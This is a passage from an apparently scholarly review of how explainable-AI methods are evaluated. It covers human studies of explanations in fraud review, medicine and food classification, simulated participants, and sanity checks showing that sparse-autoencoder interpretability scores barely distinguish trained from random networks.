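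In both experiments, the analysts also saw the data alone first, then with the score added, and then with the explanations, so practice could have affected every comparison between stages. In the second study, SHAP was the first explanation method and the random and irrelevant features came last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts got better at ignoring explanations as they went along.

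### What three analysts can show

At a fraud rate of 15%, the 500 payments in each condition included only about 75 fraudulent ones, so the margin of error for the share of fraud caught is about 11 percentage points either way. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the three real explanation methods. That drop could be due to chance, or the explanations could be doing serious harm. The first study's artificial mix had 150 fraudulent payments for each explanation method, so it measured this outcome more precisely. Researchers with few experts may do better to include extra fraudulent payments and adjust the results afterwards, although an unusual fraud rate may change how people decide.

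Studying more payments would not make up for having only three analysts. In the interviews, one analyst said that ignoring explanations that made no sense made reviews much faster, while another read and double-checked them. A team with more people like the second would probably have been slower. Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted for differences between the analysts, but no adjustment can show how other analysts would behave. This matters less for the organisation that took part, because these three were its entire staff for this work.

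The experiment showed that these displays didn't noticeably help that organisation's analysts, but it didn't show why. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, so the analysts learn nothing new from an explanation. Poor presentation is another possible reason, since the analysts wanted the important information in one window, along with evidence of how accurate earlier explanations had been. They also normally receive feedback on their mistakes, and might have learned to use the explanations better if they had received it during the experiment.

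### Eight versions of one method

SHAP scores features by their Shapley values, an idea from game theory. If the features are revealed to the model one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is revealed, over every possible order. The calculation needs stand-in values for the features that are still hidden, and different stand-ins can give different explanations.

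For the model $3a + 2b + c$ at $a = b = c = 1$, the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1 if a hidden feature counts as zero. If a hidden feature instead takes its average value, and $a$ is almost always 1 while $b$ and $c$ are usually 0, the Shapley values are about 0, 2 and 1. Both answers are correct, but $a$ appears to be the most important feature in the first and irrelevant in the second.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions that differ in this choice. Thirty-seven participants completed 3,735 case reviews from five datasets on card fraud, two kinds of credit risk, income and maternal health. For each case, they saw the model's score, usually with a bar chart of the four most influential features, and decided whether the case was a risk.

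No version significantly changed their accuracy. The odds ratios, which divide the odds of a correct decision with an explanation by the odds without one, ranged from 0.76 to 1.19. The uncertainty is large, so a useful gain remains possible. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the interval for the best version would run from about 76% to 87%.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues state in their abstract that explanations consistently increased confidence, but in the text they report a substantial increase for only three of the eight versions, with odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.6. They warn that explanations could encourage over-reliance. Their result is a reason for concern, but people can become more confident without accepting more wrong advice. In the 2022 fraud study, for instance, explanations raised the analysts' confidence without changing how often they escalated.

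Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and four of the five datasets were public benchmarks. No more than 38% of participants said they knew the subject of any one dataset. Much of this audit is therefore closer to human-grounded evaluation. The audit is also not independent of the two earlier studies, because researchers at Feedzai, a fraud detection company, took part in all three.

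### Clinicians and a biased model

Medical researchers can recruit far more professionals if they use written cases instead of current patients. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each case gave the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray of a patient with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

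The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, the ninth case came with a clinical consultation, which could serve as a human-produced baseline.

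Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' judgements were correct. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with the 95% interval.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps might therefore have prevented more than half of the 11-point harm or made it slightly worse, but they almost certainly didn't prevent all of it.

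The maps did contain a clue to the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the clinician has to infer from a highlighted bone that the model is using the patient's age, while also making a diagnosis. Colin and colleagues found the same limit of heat maps with images of foxes.

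This experiment was larger and better controlled than the fraud studies, but less like ordinary work. The clinicians couldn't order another test or examine the patient again, and no patient's care depended on their answers. Half of the AI predictions also came from a biased model, so the result shows what happens when clinicians use such a model but doesn't measure how often they would encounter one.

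### Advice that clinicians mostly ignored

Choosing an antidepressant takes much trial and error, and even experts disagree. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, 17 scenarios based on five invented patients. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient as 0 (poor), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Clinicians received the score of the drug they chose, and averaged 0.357 without AI.

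The recommendations were simulated, and one in three was wrong. Some came without an explanation. Others came with four relevant facts from the patient's history, prescribing rules written by experts, or a placebo stating only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes.

| Explanation | Average score, correct advice | Average score, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
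| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations made a significant difference when the advice was correct. With wrong advice, clinicians who saw facts about the patient scored significantly lower than they did without AI. The paper's abstract emphasises this result, but the comparison combines the effect of the wrong advice with that of the explanation. Wrong advice alone reduced the score to 0.298, and the further drop to 0.262 when the explanation was added was not significant.

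Anyone who followed every correct recommendation would have scored 1, so the clinicians must have rejected most of them. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% of the time for those who were not at all familiar with it. Explaining a recommendation can't help much if clinicians disregard the recommendation itself. Jacobs and colleagues had also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn whether to trust any particular model.

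### Medical studies with better results

Some clinical studies report benefits. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* describes a well-known 2018 study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery more accurately with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than unaided. But the researchers didn't test the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone might have helped just as much.

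*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but its experiment included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so it couldn't measure over-reliance. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have different effects and recommend testing this.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The one it considered most rigorous had 118 participants, who were not medical experts. In another of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The second increase was not significant, and practice could explain some of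 it, since the map always came last.

More researchers now include bad explanations as a control. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), doctors chose an insulin dose on their own, then after seeing the AI's dose, and then after seeing an explanation too. In ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanation with a shuffled one to check whether doctors would believe whatever they were shown. Ten cases are few, but the control is easy to add, and any of the experiments above could have used it.

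### Baselines that are not explanations

An explanation takes up space on the screen and time to read, so it should be compared with other uses of both. Two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, include such comparisons in a workflow with three steps:

1. Researchers define a concrete use case, if necessary together with people who know the work.
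2. They choose explanation methods that might suit it, and relevant baselines that are not explanations.
3. They compare all of these, using cheaper tests to narrow the list before a study with real users.

Chen and Talwalkar's group evaluated AI explanations for fraud detection (the 2022 study) and for peer review. Large conferences use software to suggest reviewers for each submitted paper, and a senior reviewer then picks the best match, often in a hurry. Highlighting the relevant parts of each candidate's documents might help the senior reviewer choose.

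One study of peer review used substitute participants and a substitute task designed with an expert on the subject. Participants read a short summary and picked the matching article from several candidates. Some saw no highlights, some saw highlights from SHAP or another existing explanation method, and some saw highlights on passages that resembled the summary. The last kind of highlight was a baseline, not meant to explain how the matching model worked.

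Participants with highlights from existing explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than those with no highlights, although most of them thought the highlights had helped. Those who saw the similar passages did better than both groups. In one example that suggests why, SHAP failed to clearly highlight a mention of rising river levels, which appeared in only one of the candidate articles and identified it as the right one. A faithful explanation of the model's score can leave out a detail that people need to make the right choice if the model gives that detail little weight.

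Because the study included the similar-passages baseline, the researchers could see that the choice of passages was the problem. Without that baseline, the results could have suggested that highlighting was a bad idea for this task. But the participants weren't senior reviewers, and Chen and Talwalkar say they still plan to test their method in more realistic conditions.

They also conclude that existing explanation methods are "not useful for decision-making", a claim much broader than these two tasks. Both projects mainly tested feature attributions, and only the fraud study used professionals doing their usual work. A retailer with a different model, or a hospital whose doctors receive regular feedback on their diagnoses, would have to run its own test.

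## Do cheaper tests predict the results of costlier ones?

Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted cheaper tests only if experiments with people had first shown what those tests could stand in for. Their table of tasks and methods would have supplied this evidence, but it is still mostly empty. A few researchers have looked for it more directly, either by running two kinds of test on the same explanations or by changing one property of an explanation and measuring how people's performance changed.

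### How correct does an explanation need to be?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people predict a model's behavior better when its explanations are more faithful. This is difficult to test with a real model because nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers have to estimate faithfulness with metrics that often disagree. Real explanation methods also differ in more than faithfulness. For example, one may draw smooth patches and another scattered dots, and people may find patches easier to read.

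The team therefore made up both the data and the classifier. Each of the 200 participants saw curves that wandered up and down at random. Each curve also contained an added peak (class A) or valley (class B), about as large as the random ones. A heat map marked the part of the curve that "the AI" had supposedly used. Because the added peak or valley determined the class, the researchers knew the correct explanation exactly. They placed the highlighted region directly over the correct one or shifted it sideways, so that the overlap was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw only one of these four versions. The maps otherwise looked the same, and they didn't give away the class, because the highlighting didn't indicate whether the region contained a peak or a valley.

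Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Correctness of the map | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Reducing the maps' correctness from 85% to 70% lowered accuracy by 8.1 points (95% interval 1.9 to 14.2), and the 70% and 55% groups both did clearly worse than the group with fully correct maps. The effect of going from 100% to 85% is uncertain, because the interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues found no significant loss and could rule out a loss of 10 points, the size they had chosen as important.

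They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make no difference. I think a steady decline fits about as well. The estimated losses for the first two steps are similar (6.6 and 8.1 points), and they left people only 4.4 points above guessing. A further loss of 10 points would have put people well below chance, so ruling out a loss that large isn't very informative.

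Even with perfect maps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the classes, while many others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the pattern correctly afterwards, while nine described a wrong one and two described none. The pattern may be hard to put into words, but some people may have learned to use the map without working out the rule. Forward simulation is itself a proxy for understanding, and about half of the people who did best on it did not show that they understood the pattern.

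The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show whether a map that is 55% correct is useless or misleading. It also measured correctness by location, so it doesn't validate deletion scores, which might not track location well. Finally, the imaginary classifier was always right, so a correct map always pointed to something sensible. When a pneumonia classifier relies on a metal marker, a correct map points to the marker, which looks like a mistake, and people may react quite differently.

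### Automatic scores for photographs

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared automatic scores with human performance on real images. In the study, 320 lay participants saw a photograph, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map or a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that give the label the highest score. Others saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. A control group saw a separate network's maps of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier.

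All three automatic scores compare a heat map with a box a person drew around the object. The "pointing game" checks whether the hottest point falls inside the box, and the other two measure how well the map and the box overlap. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, the scores had correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 with people's accuracy. For Grad-CAM on pictures of dog breeds, and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

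The true relationship may be somewhat stronger. Only about two people judged each image with each kind of map, so an image's accuracy was usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and such noise pulls correlations towards zero. The analysis also covered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it tested whether well-placed maps help people accept right labels but not whether they help people reject wrong ones.

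Agreement with a human's box also indicates plausibility rather than faithfulness, and *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that confusing the two is a form of confirmation bias. The result from Nguyen and colleagues is therefore evidence against using such agreement as a proxy for usefulness, but it doesn't show whether deletion scores would do better. Baer and colleagues report that Colin and colleagues found no clear link between faithfulness metrics and people's predictions in their husky, leaf and fox experiments. On some of the images, more faithful methods were associated with worse predictions. However, the methods also differed in how their maps looked, a problem that Baer's design avoids.

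Human tests have a limitation as well, because the ranking of an explanation can depend on the mix of cases even when the participants and their task stay the same. In the photograph study, people shown similar photographs were right 76.1% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 72.4% for people who saw only the label and confidence. On dog breeds, the similar photographs lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. But the classifier was wrong on two-thirds of these images, half of which the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. When they left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs, similar photographs came first on dogs too, with 82.9%.

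### Predicting the AI or deciding with it

Simulation tests with lay people are supposed to stand in for tests of real decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had already found that people who could predict a clear pricing model well didn't make better use of it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of task directly, using the same pictures and two types of explanation for both.

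Online participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI classified each plate by whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of its nutrients, and it was correct 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four other plates that the AI had rated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either type could reveal a mistake. For example, the four "similar" plates for a picture of churros with chocolate sauce held sweet potato fries.

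In the first experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Everyone who got explanations saw both types, one in each half of the session.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the AI* | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
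| Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| *Deciding with the AI* | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this type | 37% | 63% |

People's preferences and trust ratings both reversed between the tasks. In the second experiment, people preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but they caught far more of the AI's errors with the similar plates. The students in Hase and Bansal's study also gave ratings that didn't predict their accuracy.

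The accuracy results conflict less than the preferences do. Neither experiment found a significant difference in overall accuracy between the two types of explanation. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the figures in the table give an overall accuracy in the decision task of about 74% with the plates and 73% with the ingredients. The prediction task did not reveal the 15-point difference on the AI's errors. If those errors came at the same points as in the first experiment, each person saw only three of them with each type. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

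They suspect the reason is effort. People can't predict an AI without studying its explanation, so in that task they prefer the type that is easier to follow, and they had rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. People making their own decision can skip the explanation and accept the advice. A third study, in which 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, offers some support. Having to talk about the explanations presumably made them pay attention, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but the idea fits the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, where whether explanations helped also depended on the effort of checking.

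Buçinca and colleagues class their decision task as application-grounded because ordinary people are the intended users of a nutrition aid. But participants were answering a quiz rather than choosing meals to eat, so results from real dietary choices could differ from the quiz results as much as the results of the two experiments differed from each other.

### Simulated participants

If people are the expensive part of a user study, a computer might take their place. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose training a machine-learning model, which they call an agent, to do the participants' task:

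1. The researcher builds a dataset of questions. Each item contains what a participant would see, such as a person's record and a SHAP explanation, together with the right answer.
2. The agent trains on some of the items, much as participants learn from practice examples.
3. The researcher tests the agent on new items, then repeats the procedure with a new agent for every explanation method under consideration.

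An agent's accuracy measures how much useful information the explanation contains for that task. The researcher can then drop the methods that did badly and test the rest on people. Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks: predicting a model's output, judging whether the output would rise if one feature increased, and detecting faults in the training data. They compared the agents' results with those of earlier user studies and a new one of their own. When the agents' results differed significantly between two explanations, the researchers found a similar gap among people.

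The earlier study of the prediction task, by Hase and Bansal, often had margins of error of 10 points either way, so it is not hard to get results that agree with it. The agent also sees an explanation of every test input, which Hase and Bansal's students did not in the forward test.

An agent can do better or worse than people on the same task. It doesn't get tired, overlook details or trust a confident display, which may be why Grad-CAM maps seemed to help a small network but not people in the study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues. But people know things about the world that an agent can't learn from a few thousand examples. Chen and colleagues warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) also calls it unrealistic to replace people with agents, because cognitive biases affect human decisions.

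Language models do have general knowledge and need no training for each task. *ConSim* (2025) uses them as simulated users to test explanations based on concepts. It cites earlier work in which conclusions from such users tended to correlate with those of human studies. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny and Bewley (2026) gave tasks to models that can also read images and compared the results with people's. All the models showed some positive agreement with people, and those from OpenAI and Qwen were generally the closest. Neither paper recommends giving up human studies.

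The choice of language model could change the conclusion. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), which is about simulated participants in general, describes a study in which different models gave significantly different responses to the same written specification. Only one model reproduced the simple expectation that question wording sways economists less than lay people. Hong and Roth's machine judges often disagreed with the student volunteers. Most of those students used language models often, so the judges' agreement with the general public might differ.

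Simulated participants seem least suited to measuring over-reliance. A language model that can already recognize churros will reject the wrong label "sweet potato fries", whatever the explanation. A researcher would have to show that the model accepts wrong advice about as often as people do, and for the same kinds of explanation.

### Choosing criteria by use

Few researchers expect a single measure to show whether an explanation is good. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), for example, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as complementary. Researchers disagree more about which of these a particular study should measure.

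Liao, Zhang and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, argue in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) that whether a cheaper test predicts the results of a costlier one depends on what people want the explanation for. They extend the 2017 proposal by arguing that when a test with real users is too expensive, researchers should design the cheaper test around the properties that matter most for the intended use. For example, someone deciding whether to accept a model's advice needs to know when the model is unsure, and a simulation test doesn't measure whether the explanation shows this. A better cheap test for that use might ask people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain.

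To find out which properties matter, they surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with experience of investing. Participants rated 12 criteria from 1 to 5 for up to six uses. These are some of the combined averages:

| Criterion | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Completeness | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.07 | 3.60 |
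| Conveying the model's uncertainty | 4.31 | 4.06 |

Liao and colleagues suggest using such ratings as weights. Suppose two methods score the same except that one is easier to understand and the other is more complete, by the same amount. The first would rank higher for supporting decisions, where ease of understanding has a weight of 4.07 and completeness 3.34, and the second would rank higher for auditing, where the weights are 3.60 and 4.28.

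The survey found no significant difference between applications such as hiring and medical diagnosis, but with about seven experts per application, it could easily have missed one. A more basic problem is that the ratings are opinions about what would help. In the meal experiment, most people said the explanation with which they caught fewer errors was more helpful. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that opinions may not reflect behaviour and call for experiments to check the weights.

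### Testing the parts separately

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, divide an explanation system into a part that extracts information from the model and a part that presents it to somebody. If a user study of the whole system fails, researchers can't tell which part was at fault, as happened in the fraud studies. They propose checking the extraction with formal tests and reserving user studies for the presentation, in the setting where people will use it. They compare this to software testing, in which programmers test each component alone, then test the components together, and finally check whether the whole program meets its users' needs.

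The separation also makes it easier to see which failures are dangerous. A correct explanation that nobody understands wastes effort. A convincing but wrong explanation can do harm, and a user study alone might give it an excellent score.

Sokol and Vogt conclude that a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation would need only formal tests, because earlier studies have already tested that type on people. This would save a lot of money. They apply the idea to counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the output. They are also sceptical of using language models as study participants, because every setting in which people use explanations is different.

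That scepticism is hard to reconcile with the shortcut, because if results from one setting don't carry over to another, earlier user studies of a type of explanation can't show that it will work in a new use. Heat maps are as familiar as any type, yet in the experiments by Colin and colleagues they helped people with huskies but not with foxes. Formal tests can still rule out bad explanations before a user study, and the losses at 70% and 55% correctness in Baer's experiment are a good reason to run them. But although the maps in the top group were correct by design, more than half of the people who used them scored below 80% accuracy.

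## Do interpretability scores tell trained networks from random ones?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have no list of correct explanations to compare theirs with, and they rely mostly on formal scores. This raises the same question as the 2018 saliency tests, which is whether the scores would be any lower if the network had learned nothing. Most of the evidence concerns one popular tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

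### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) in a text as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that the model represents more features than the list has numbers, with each feature given its own direction in the space of activations. The directions can overlap with little interference because only a few features are active at once.

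An SAE is a small network that researchers train to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak signals to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent. In the standard version, training minimises

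$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\,\big],$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the total activity of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. Some newer types limit the number of active latents directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the $k$ largest for each token.

Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4) and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the vector exactly by setting the first two latents to 3 and 4, or by setting the third to 5. The total activity is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the single latent. The loss depends only on reconstruction accuracy and total activity, not on how the model later uses the vector.

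### The usual scores

- *Explained variance* is $1 - \mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 / \mathbb{E}\|x-\mathbb{E}x\|^2$. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always giving the average vector.
- *Sparsity*, or L0, is the average number of active latents per token.
- *Sparse probing* measures how accurately one latent, or a handful, can classify texts by a labelled concept such as language or profession.
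- *Causal editing* tests whether changing latents changes the model's output in the intended way. The tester replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The model should then say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others alone.
- The *auto-interpretability score* measures how well a language model can predict when a latent is active from a written description of it.

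Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compute the auto-interpretability score like this:

1. They run the model on a large collection of text and record where a latent is active.
2. They show up to 15 of the passages with the strongest activity to a language model, which writes a short description, such as "math expressions".
3. They put together 100 test passages, 50 in which the latent is active at various strengths and 50 random ones in which it isn't.
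4. A second language model sees the description and predicts for each passage whether the latent is active.
5. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5. They average it over 200 randomly chosen latents.

This is forward simulation in which the participant is a language model and predicts the activity of an internal unit instead of the explained model's output. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls the version with whole passages "detection". In "fuzzing", the judge sees a highlighted token and decides whether the latent is active on it. In the older and more compute-intensive "simulation", the judge predicts how strongly the latent is active at a specific token. In each version, a high score means that the description fits the latent, but the latent may still play no part in anything the model learned to do.

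### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had numbers, with 32 active at a time. They then trained SAEs in the same way on four altered versions of each model:

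- a version in which they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix
- the same, except that they kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input
- the model's own weights as they were before training began
- a control with trained weights, in which they gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred

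For each SAE, 100 latents were scored by fuzzing. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the accuracy curves for the trained model and the three random ones overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random models' reconstruction scores were also closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Using ten times as much training text on two of the models gave similar results.

Heap and colleagues report that random models scored relatively low at the smallest sizes and that the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. They also found that the auto-interpretability score does not always reflect large differences between SAEs. On the one-billion-parameter model, very small SAEs with four active latents reconstructed the activations much less well than the standard ones but got similar auto-interpretability scores.

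### How words pass through random weights

A random network still gives a word the same input vector wherever it occurs in a text. If enough of that vector remains after the layers, an SAE can learn a latent for the word. A language model can then describe the latent as "the word *trainers*" and predict its activity almost perfectly.

Heap and colleagues' examples fit this account. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent was active on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical equipment and sports shoes. In a randomised model, another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Both latents respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning.

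The mathematics is simple for one layer without nonlinearities. Suppose an activation vector is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse list of what the text contains, the columns of $D$ are directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A layer with random weights $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon .$$

The directions have changed but the sparse list $z$ has not, so an SAE has the same structure to find. Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small nonlinear network with random weights, and even plain noise became easier to describe with few active latents. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

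To see whether the SAEs had found the same kinds of latent, the researchers used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and also easy to describe. The SAEs had therefore found different kinds of latent, but the average auto-interpretability score did not show this.

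Heap and colleagues conclude that the common scores are useful but insufficient, and that researchers should routinely compare them with scores from random networks. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained model than from a random one. They also note that a random network computes something simple, which an SAE might describe faithfully. Yona and Greenfeld defended saliency maps with a similar argument.

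### Earlier controls and replies

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had already tried an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its latents were for single tokens such as "span" and "file", according to a passage quoted in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the newer result. The researchers could make little sense of the other latents and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does. Heap and colleagues say that auto-interpretability scores did separate the trained model from the random one in the 2023 study. They also cite work on chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because its concepts are rare and line up with words, whereas a knight fork need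 not be rare in a chess game.

Several people in the forum discussion blamed the scoring method rather than the SAEs. A latent for one token is the easiest kind to describe, so an SAE full of them gets a high average score. One commenter said that an SAE on a random model would never produce the clearly positional latent he had found in a trained model, but nobody in the thread tested this.

If single-token latents are the cause, leaving them out before scoring should lower the random models' scores more than the trained ones'. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* suggests that this would exclude few latents in later layers. Among 3.5 million latents from five models, the single-token ones were concentrated in the first layer. Scoring latents without a written description probably wouldn't help. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* proposes asking a judge to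 find the one passage that doesn't activate a latent among several that do, much like the 2009 intrusion test for topic models. A judge could do this easily for a single-token latent, because every passage but one would contain the same token, such as "trainers".

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and stopped part of the SAE from learning. They used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, and compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

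- With a *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started.
- With a *frozen encoder*, random weights determine which inputs activate each latent, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

According to the abstract, these baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the baseline figures come from more than one baseline. The table gives averages over three training runs for one SAE type on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents.

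| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No restricted SAE matches full training in every column. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing.

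In the paper's appendix, Korznikov and colleagues test 30 such differences for each score, from three layers, two SAE types and five restricted versions (they drew some of the random vectors in two ways). Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on causal editing. They write that roughly a quarter of the probing and editing gaps were not significant, but the actual share was 19 of 60, nearly a third. Those 19 results are inconclusive because each SAE had only three runs.

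The best restricted SAE for each score was 7% to 13% worse than fully trained SAEs on explained variance and 0.2% to 9.5% worse on probing. On causal editing, it ranged from 2.7% worse to 2.3% better.

### Which half of the autoencoder a score depends on

The auto-interpretability score and sparse probing use only the latents' activity, which the encoder produces. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its good results on these two measures are not surprising. An SAE with a frozen encoder is the more relevant control, and its auto-interpretability score was clearly lower. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that an SAE with entirely random weights scored 0.54 on detection and 0.55 on fuzzing, close to chance.

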